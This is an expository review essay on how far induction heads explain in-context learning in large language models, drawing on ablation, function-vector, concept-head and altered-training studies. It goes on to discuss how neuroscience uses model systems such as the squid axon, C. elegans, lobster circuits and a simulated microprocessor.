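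The experiment also provides some evidence on configuration, meaning whether induction heads occupy corresponding regions of weight space. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no study that had tested this. The hand-built circuit shows that induction heads need not share exact weights to work equally well. But across other seeds and donors, Fittschen and colleagues found the same statistical pattern in how neurons produced the first layer's constant. Circuits may therefore share a way of arranging their weights while using different directions in the residual stream. Singh and colleagues had already seen these directions differ between seeds of their small labelling network.

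## Larger language models: how much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, so their evidence for those models was mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time in training as in-context learning improved. Later researchers ablated heads in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and many of them measured few-shot accuracy instead of how much loss falls over the context. The two measures depend on partly different heads.

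### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with their averages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

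Some tasks used patterns that rarely occur in ordinary text. In the repetition task, "Foo" labels sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" labels random letters. In a word task, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Matching exact words was not enough in the word task, because when the models had to label "mango shark", no example in the prompt paired "mango" with an animal. Without examples, both models guessed, with accuracy close to 50 per cent. With ten examples, their accuracy was as follows:

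| Model and task | All heads | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B therefore cost it 32 percentage points on the repetition task.

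Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary classification tasks, compared with no examples. When they ablated the top 1 per cent of heads in Llama-3-8B, this improvement shrank by 64 per cent on recognising subjective sentences, compared with 12 per cent when they ablated random heads. On sentiment classification, the ablated model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was the only task where ablating the top heads was not clearly more harmful than ablating random ones.

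They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier. For example, a colon could no longer attend to the labels after previous colons. In Llama-3-8B, this usually reduced performance nearly as much as removing the heads did, and in InternLM2-20B it reduced performance more than removing them.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) found that in-context learning depends similarly on induction heads in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on text and speech. Each prompt contained written sentences paired with recordings of them, followed by a new sentence for the model to speak. The model learned the task from one example, even when the example and the new sentence had no words in common.

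The researchers removed the 50 heads, about 5 per cent of the total, with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech tokens. The model then got far fewer words right, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Half of the 50 heads also ranked in the top 50 for text. Removing only the 25 that were specific to speech reduced accuracy about as much as removing all 50.

Both sets of results show that few-shot performance depends on some heads with high prefix-matching scores. But these heads may also have other functions, and neither pair of ablations controlled for those.

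### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry a representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
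3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

If $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$, the head's score on that prompt is

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the score is 0.06. Because the average output comes from many different prompts, it retains little information about any particular word, so a head that scores well must be contributing something about the task.

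Todd and colleagues found the function-vector heads by averaging each head's scores over many tasks. To get the function vector for one task, they added up these heads' average outputs on that task. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they used ten of the 448 heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
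|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked outside the question-and-answer format. Given the start of a sentence about what a word means, GPT-J continued with the word's antonym 55 per cent of the time with the vector, compared with 1.5 per cent without it.

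Function-vector heads look a little like induction heads because, at the end of the prompt, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head may do the same, since each answer follows the same punctuation mark that ends the prompt. However, some function-vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

This resemblance limits what Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment can show. A head that can't attend to the labels in the examples can neither copy them nor use them to work out the task.

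### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens, and for function vectors using Todd and colleagues' method. They then compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score.

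In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function-vector heads were also slightly deeper in the network than induction heads. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score.

An ablation can therefore be misleading even when the two groups have no heads in common. If researchers remove the top 10 per cent of heads by induction score, they will probably also remove many function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, but the two accuracy curves converged as they removed more heads.

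They then repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed heads by induction score, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed heads by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Removing either kind of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

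The results differed when Yin and Steinhardt measured how much loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either type of head had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore arises because two different measures are both called in-context learning.

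The comparison of few-shot accuracy is somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads because they raised the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads because of where they attended in random text. We would expect heads selected for helping with few-shot tasks to matter on other few-shot tasks too. The ablations also can't measure how much the heads in both top groups contribute, because both ablations exclude them.

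Another problem is that some heads with high prefix-matching scores lower the right token's logit. Removing them along with heads that copy could have a small net effect, even if each kind matters a great deal, because their effects offset each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found this kind of cancellation among heads that respond to the labels in the examples.

Wang's prompts gave four labelled pairs of numbers, and the model had to infer the rule behind the labels. In one Pythia model, removing the heads that supported the right label lowered that label's log-probability relative to the wrong label's by 0.25 nats. Removing the heads that suppressed the right label raised this relative log-probability by 0.29 nats, and removing both groups barely changed it. Across three models and two families of rules, removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4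 to 6.8 percentage points.

Todd and colleagues' score is higher for heads that help, so it should exclude most suppressing heads. Cancellation is a bigger concern for ablations that select heads by prefix matching, but Wang did not test those.

The overlap between the two kinds of head doesn't easily explain Crosbie and Shutova's results either. They caused large drops in performance by removing only 1 per cent of heads, while the typical function-vector head in Yin and Steinhardt's models ranked well below the top 1 per cent for induction. The choice of tasks probably matters too. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, a head could copy the label from the prompt. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from Todd and colleagues, whose collection includes antonyms, translations and capital cities, for which the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer.

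The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues found that both their grown model and one that applies the same layers repeatedly relied more on induction heads, though function-vector heads remained important.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

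They suggested two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective one, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied.

Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowered accuracy considerably. But that explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads formed, well before function-vector heads appeared. Induction may therefore contribute to few-shot learning early in training, even if the finished model depends on it much less.

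### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They placed a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", after a string of random tokens, and then repeated the string. They took one head's output at the point where "w" should come next, patched it into a run with different earlier text, and checked whether this made the model more likely to produce "ax" after "w". A head that copies only the next token would promote "w", so a head that also promotes "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. To find ordinary token-copying heads, they used random tokens throughout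 and measured the effect on the next token.

The two searches found mostly different heads, which Feucht and colleagues called concept induction heads and token induction heads. If the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window", the token it is about to copy. A concept head attends to "ane", by which point the model has read the whole word and can represent its meaning.

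To see what each kind of head does, they ablated one kind at a time and gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list, such as the words' English translations. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

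The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or through their meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning there.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in Python code more compactly. The researchers compared this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could reach a word's meaning but not its spelling.

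Concept heads and function-vector heads also do different things. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts instead, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same. The two roles overlap somewhat, since in each of the two Llama models one head had the highest score for both.

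Concept heads are a good candidate for the looser form of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed, in which a head matches and copies meanings. But they attend to the end of the next word, so the standard prefix-matching test on random tokens will miss most of them. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described scored highly on that test, whereas Feucht and colleagues mention concept heads with scores of up to 0.20. Ablations that select heads by prefix matching therefore provide little evidence about concept heads. Counting concept heads as induction heads would also broaden the 2022 hypothesis beyond the definition used in most of the evidence for it.

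### Training without a reward for copying

These ablations show what trained models depend on. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) changed the training to test whether few-shot abilities can develop without many strong induction heads.

They removed the incentive to copy because their early attempts to suppress induction heads directly had failed. When they penalised attention to the token after an earlier match, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of each induction head that formed in a 160-million-parameter model, but the model then developed about three times as many induction heads.

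In the resulting method, Hapax, the model gets no training signal for a token if the same pair of tokens has occurred earlier in the context. The loss leaves out position $j$ if

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

In "the cat sat and the cat ran", this rule leaves out the second "cat" because "the cat" has already occurred, but it keeps "ran". The model still receives every token as input. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

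The researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and the other with Hapax, which left out the loss on 31.7 per cent of the tokens. They then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, where the model must generate an answer instead of selecting it from the question, with five examples in each prompt.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hapax |
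|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Abstractive tasks, examples chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Abstractive tasks, no example with the same answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. A third model that lost the same number of tokens, chosen at random, copied with 93.5 per cent accuracy after 5,000 steps, so the choice of tokens caused Hapax's lower accuracy. Hapax also did much worse on most tasks where the answer was one of the words in the question. For example, it chose the first of three words with 19 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary model.

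The last two rows of the table differ because some abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers. In sentiment classification, the ordinary model scored 65 per cent when the examples could include the right label and 3 per cent when that label was excluded, so it was apparently copying a label from the prompt. But excluding the right label favours Hapax, because a model that has learned not to repeat text is less likely to copy a wrong label.

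The comparison may be fairest on tasks where this choice makes almost no difference. On synonyms, antonyms, plurals and past tenses, the ordinary model averaged 30 per cent and Hapax 40 per cent. On translation into English, they scored 4 and 6 per cent respectively. These accuracies are low, especially for translation, but they don't suggest that suppressing copying harmed abstraction. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, and two more seeds of the smaller models showed the same general pattern.

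Function-vector heads also formed under Hapax, and the abstractive tasks depended on them. This counts against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's first explanation, because it shows that a model can acquire function-vector heads without first forming many strong induction heads. Some function-vector heads may still normally develop from induction heads.

The measure based on falling loss rose abruptly in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but worsened during Hapax training. When Şahin and colleagues used only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model's score did not rise abruptly, and the two models scored about the same. The jump in the original measure therefore mainly reflects the ability to copy.

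Abstractive learning may still need some induction. The Hapax model could still copy random tokens about a third as accurately as the ordinary model. It also kept previous-token heads and some heads with high prefix-matching scores, though six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the correct token's logit.

A stricter version of Hapax also left out near-copies, such as the same word with and without a preceding space. It reduced copying by 89 per cent, and accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 12.8 per cent when no example had the same answer. That may mean some induction is useful, but this version also discarded the loss on more than half of all tokens, many of them unrelated to copying. The experiment is good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning doesn't require the phase change or a large set of strong induction heads, but it doesn't show whether a model could do it with no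 induction heads at all.

### Where the 2022 hypothesis stands

The answer depends on which ability "in-context learning" refers to. The grades below are for token induction heads, which pass the standard test on random tokens.

| Ability | Role of induction heads in large models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying arbitrary tokens | Main mechanism | Strong: ablations in several models |
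| Falling loss along a text | Major, mostly through copying | Medium: ablations up to 7 billion parameters, altered training up to 2.8 billion |
| Few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt | Substantial, but hard to separate from function-vector heads | Medium: ablations up to 20 billion parameters |
| Few-shot tasks with a new answer | Probably small in finished models, where function-vector and concept heads matter more | Medium: ablations and altered training agree |

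Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as falling loss, and their hypothesis has held up fairly well for that measure. It is probably wrong for large models as a claim about few-shot learning in general. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues also link the causal evidence from ablations to attention-only models and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

Evidence for the largest models remains limited. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusions covered models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the relative importance of the two kinds of head was still changing with model size.

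## Worms, crabs and squid: how neuroscience uses model systems

Researchers who study induction heads work mostly on networks small enough to ablate or retrain, and then have to find out how much of what they learn applies to larger ones. Neuroscientists similarly concentrate on a few model systems, which are species (or parts of an animal) that many laboratories study in depth in the hope of learning about other species.

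Researchers choose a model species partly because it is convenient to study. A laboratory can keep thousands of fruit flies, so geneticists can screen them for a mutation and see what goes wrong when a gene fails. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is transparent, so researchers can watch the activity of its neurons under a microscope. As more laboratories use a species, they develop genetic tools and maps for it, which gives other laboratories a reason to choose it too.

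This effort is useful only if the findings carry over to other animals, and biologists expect that they will because animals share ancestors. Troy Littleton, for example, studies synapses, the junctions between neurons, in flies. Almost all the genes and proteins he encounters have direct counterparts in humans, according to a 2023 article from the Picower Institute at MIT.

### The squid axon

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published five papers explaining how a nerve cell produces its electrical impulse, the action potential. They worked on a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. With a technique called voltage clamp, they held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value and measured the current. Voltage and current affect each other during an impulse, so fixing the voltage let them measure how the membrane responds to it.

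They described the current as the sum of a potassium current, a sodium current and a leak:

$$I = \bar g_K\, n^4 (V - E_K) + \bar g_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - E_{Na}) + g_L (V - E_L)$$

Here $V$ is the membrane voltage, and each $E$ is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. $\bar g_K$ and $\bar g_{Na}$ are the maximum conductances, and $g_L$ is constant. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. For example, if $n$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the potassium conductance rises from 6 to 66 per cent of its maximum. A small increase in voltage raises $m$, which lets sodium in and increases the voltage further. The higher voltage also lowers $h$ and raises $n$, but more slowly, and these changes bring the voltage back down.

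*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024) recounts that Hodgkin and Huxley's model reproduced the impulse's shape, the threshold for firing, the recovery period afterwards and the impulse's speed along the fibre. They built the model without knowing the physical parts involved. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) points out that their papers never mention ion channels, the proteins that let the ions through.

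Researchers could use the same form of equations for other animals, but not the same list of currents. Mammals have more than 50 genes for the pores of voltage-gated channels, and models of their neurons need more than two voltage-gated currents. The squid model also describes only a short piece of axon, not a whole neuron. Its success shows that a tractable preparation can answer a narrow question when researchers can measure the answer precisely.

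### The worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. They also know the worm's genome and cell types. Yet Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that the understanding of how this structure produces behaviour was "frustratingly incomplete".

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how they affect one another. Some signals also spread outside the synapses. The Picower Institute describes how Steven Flavell's laboratory studied hungry worms, which stop and linger when they find food. A neuron called NSM releases serotonin, which inhibits the neurons that drive movement. The worm has six kinds of serotonin receptor, so Flavell's team studied how each responds, alone and in combination, and mapped which neurons carry which receptors. They used this information,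 which the wiring diagram alone could not have supplied, to build a model that predicts how a release of serotonin changes activity across the brain.

The Transmitter's essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes a complete simulation of the worm. Existing data are too sparse and come from different animals, according to the essay. It proposes stimulating neurons one at a time or in groups, recording how all the others respond, and then mapping the molecules and connections of the same worm.

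### Twenty million lobster circuits

Even a wiring diagram that included the strength of every synapse might not be enough. The evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. The ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker of one AB neuron and two PD neurons inhibits the LP and PY neurons, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends, LP first.

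Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely an animal has to set this circuit to get the right rhythm. They simplified it to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, with seven synapses between them. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like real neurons of their type in isolation. Each of the three synapses onto PY could have six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and each of the other four could have five. The number of possible circuits is therefore

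$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

They simulated all of them, which took several months. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent, the three neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length, and kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within two standard deviations of its mean in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

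These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Even among circuits that differed from a chosen one by less than 10 per cent on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range.

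Still, almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test. A circuit's settings have to suit one another. Suppose, as a toy example, that a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to 300. One animal might have strengths of 3 and 100, and another 100 and 3. Averaging the two animals gives 51.5 for each synapse and a product of about 2,652, so a circuit built from the averages would fail even though both animals are healthy. Neuroscientists often average over animals, assuming that the differences are noise, and Prinz and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a mistake.

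The converse also holds. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when the neurons had different internal properties.

A simulation can't show which of the workable settings lobsters actually use. Prinz and colleagues called their model semi-realistic, and noted that a real circuit must also keep working when chemicals modulate it, which may rule out many of the settings. But experimenters have found that conductances in the same identified neuron differ several-fold between animals, which suggests that much of the variation is real. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result in another kind of model, where seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

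Circuits that look identical in normal conditions can still respond differently to interference, so an experimenter who only compares outputs would miss these differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic network, which shifts the timing of its bursts and reveals connection strengths that the normal rhythm hides.

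### Marr's levels and the need for a theory of behaviour

The lobster results raise the question of what two circuits have in common if their parts differ. In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr offered a way to answer it by separating three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out those steps.

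Take a barn owl hunting in the dark. At the computational level, its problem is to work out the direction of a sound from what reaches its two ears. The sound arrives at the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance $d$ apart, the sound comes from an angle $\theta$ to one side, and $c$ is the speed of sound, the difference in arrival time is roughly

$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

For ears 5 centimetres apart and a sound 30 degrees to the left, this is about 73 microseconds.

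Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for using this difference in 1948. Signals from the ears travel along delay lines to a row of coincidence detectors, each of which responds most when both signals arrive together. The detector that receives the left ear's signal with an extra delay of 73 microseconds responds most to this sound. The position of the most active detector therefore represents the sound's direction. At the implementation level, anatomists and physiologists later found delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain, largely as Jeffress had predicted.

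Krakauer and colleagues use this case to argue that interpreting circuit data requires a theory of the behaviour. They doubt that even extensive recording and staining would have revealed the owl's method if researchers hadn't known what to look for. They also point out that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit. A researcher who generalised from owls to gerbils would have identified the problem correctly but got the algorithm and circuit wrong.

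They argue more broadly that a causal experiment is not enough to explain a behaviour. Switching neurons on or off can show that a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but not what steps the circuit performs. Writing that it "is involved in" the behaviour only restates the result. In Parkinson's disease, for example, the loss of dopamine makes movements slow, and restoring it partly reverses this. This establishes a cause but doesn't explain why the movements are slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that patients have less implicit motivation to move fast. Researchers then designed similar tasks for mice, found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of movement, and reduced that vigour by suppressing the cells.

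Researchers can also miss a circuit by using an unsuitable task. Weakly electric fish sense objects by how those objects distort the fish's own electric field. For years, experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish treats as signals from other fish. Prey causes only a small, local distortion. After researchers tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and began using local distortions, they discovered that the hindbrain filters the two kinds of signal differently.

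The Transmitter essay on simulating the worm defends nearly the opposite strategy. It argues that the brain has hundreds of regions and thousands of cell types, so almost any particular hypothesis will be wrong and researchers should first measure the parts and their interactions. It cites the squid axon and the crab ganglion as successes of this approach. But in both cases researchers already had an exact description of the impulse or rhythm they wanted to explain, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Nobody has a comparably complete description of the worm's behaviour, so more measurements may not be enough.

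*A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* (2023) criticises Marr's scheme for putting the whole of neuroscience, from molecules to brain regions, on the implementation level. It proposes instead starting with behaviour, explaining it with an algorithmic model whose components researchers can relate to brain measurements, and then breaking those components down into smaller mechanisms.

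### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether the methods of neuroscience reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied these methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and ran each for ten seconds with nobody playing.

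"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" had a perfect wiring diagram of its chip and could record every transistor. Its lesion experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether a video game still drew its first frame.

| Method | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring diagram | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
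| Lesioning each transistor | 1,560 stop all three games, 200 stop two and 186 stop only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating activity to the screen | Some transistors are strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples shown do not control brightness directly |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that resemble those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
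| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which is correct | In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | This reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these findings are true, but together they did not reveal how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with a few modules such as registers and an arithmetic unit. The lesion results are perhaps the most instructive, because a researcher could easily conclude from them that 186 transistors are specific to one game. Those transistors perform simple operations that the other two games happened not to need for drawing their first frame.

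Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Brains are noisier and far more parallel, and they evolved rather than being engineered. But most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller and more orderly and the researchers had complete access to it. A stronger criticism is that the experiments were poor. Krakauer and colleagues object that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly count as behaviour, and that an engineer would begin by studying what the game requires of the chip.

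Jonas and Kording largely agree. They wrote that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. The study is therefore good evidence against using these methods without hypotheses, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

### Motifs as the brain's adders

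Neuroscientists don't have a list of the brain's standard parts, but circuit motifs are candidates. One of the best known is lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress their neighbours. Researchers first found it in the eyes of horseshoe crabs. Suppose each cell's response is its own input minus a fifth of each neighbour's:

$$r_i = e_i - 0.2\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

If the inputs along a row are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, the four middle cells respond with 6, 4, 14 and 12. The two cells at the boundary differ by 10, but the cells on either side of them differ by only 6, so the circuit exaggerates the boundary.

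Normalisation instead divides each input by the total activity plus a constant:

$$r_i = \frac{e_i}{\sigma + \sum_j e_j}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, inputs of 2 and 6 give responses of 0.20 and 0.60. Making both inputs ten times as strong raises the responses only to 0.24 and 0.73. The responses keep the same ratio and depend little on the overall input strength, much as a face remains recognisable in dim or bright light.

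Other motifs help an animal choose between actions. Koyama and colleagues described one such circuit in zebrafish larvae in 2016, and *Motor Control* explains how it works. A sound excites a giant neuron that makes the larva turn away from the sound. The sound also excites inhibitory neurons that mainly suppress the giant neuron on the other side. These inhibitory neurons inhibit each other too, which helps the larva turn quickly and reliably in one direction. *Motor Control* notes that neuroscientists understand relatively few motifs this well.

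*The Circuit Motif as a Conceptual Tool for Multilevel Neuroscience* (Braganza and Beck, 2018) argues that motifs can connect the levels. Neuroscientists can now manipulate chosen cells in behaving animals, but without clear hypotheses they are prone to conceptual and statistical errors because there are so many possible effects. A motif provides hypotheses because it has a known form and a suspected computation. For example, if a circuit normalises its input, its inhibitory cells should respond to total activity, and blocking them should make it harder for the animal to tell certain stimuli apart. Researchers can test the first prediction in cells and the second in behaviour.

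Braganza and colleagues (2020) followed this approach in *Quantitative properties of a feedback circuit predict frequency-dependent pattern separation*. They studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that probably helps to keep similar memories apart. Its cells excite neurons that inhibit them in return, which can produce both lateral inhibition and normalisation. The researchers measured this inhibition and found that it rose steeply as the share of active cells went from 0 to 4 per cent. In a computational model, the feedback made similar input patterns more distinct, especially at certain rhythms.

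The measurements were essential because a motif's wiring diagram does not determine its behavior. Prinz and colleagues' circuits all had the same basic layout, but most did not produce the pyloric rhythm. A motif therefore suggests a good hypothesis about a computation, but researchers still have to measure the circuit's connections and cells.

### Too few species?

Neuroscientists used to study a much wider range of animals. Eve Marder, one of the researchers behind the lobster simulations, recalls in The Transmitter's *The non-model organism "renaissance" has arrived* that neuroscientists in the 1960s and 1970s looked for an animal that was expert at the task they wanted to study. So they used squid to study the nerve impulse and barn owls to study how animals locate sounds. By the end of the century, most had moved to a few standard species. The US National Institutes of Health listed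 13 model organisms in 1999, and in 2004 it encouraged researchers to use animals with existing genetic tools.

The objection is that studying one species in depth cannot show which findings are peculiar to it. Sam Reiter of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology argues that people study mice in the hope that the findings generalise, and that only a comparison with other animals can show whether they do. Some findings in mice do not hold in people. The Picower Institute describes work in which Myriam Heiman's laboratory compared blood vessels in the brains of the two species. In both, the vessels differ along their length, but the genes responsible vary widely between mice and people, which may help to explain why some ways of delivering drugs work only in mice. Her team also identified human cells that are especially vulnerable in two neurodegenerative diseases and have no equivalent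 in mice.

Defenders of the standard species reply that researchers cannot do the necessary experiments on people, and that many mechanisms carry over to people. Mriganka Sur discovered in mice that a protein called IGF-1 is central to Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder. The protein works the same way in people, and in 2023 US regulators approved the first treatment for the disorder.

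Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about how to divide the effort. Researchers who share a species can study it in detail, while studying a second one lets them test how far the results extend. Such tests are becoming easier because gene editing, sequencing and automated tracking of behaviour now work in many animals. Some researchers choose a species for its evolutionary distance. Brady Weissbourd developed the jellyfish *Clytia hemisphaerica* as a model partly because its ancestors split from ours about 600 million years ago. If its nervous system shares a feature with ours, the feature may date back to the earliest nervous systems, which comparing mice with people could not show.

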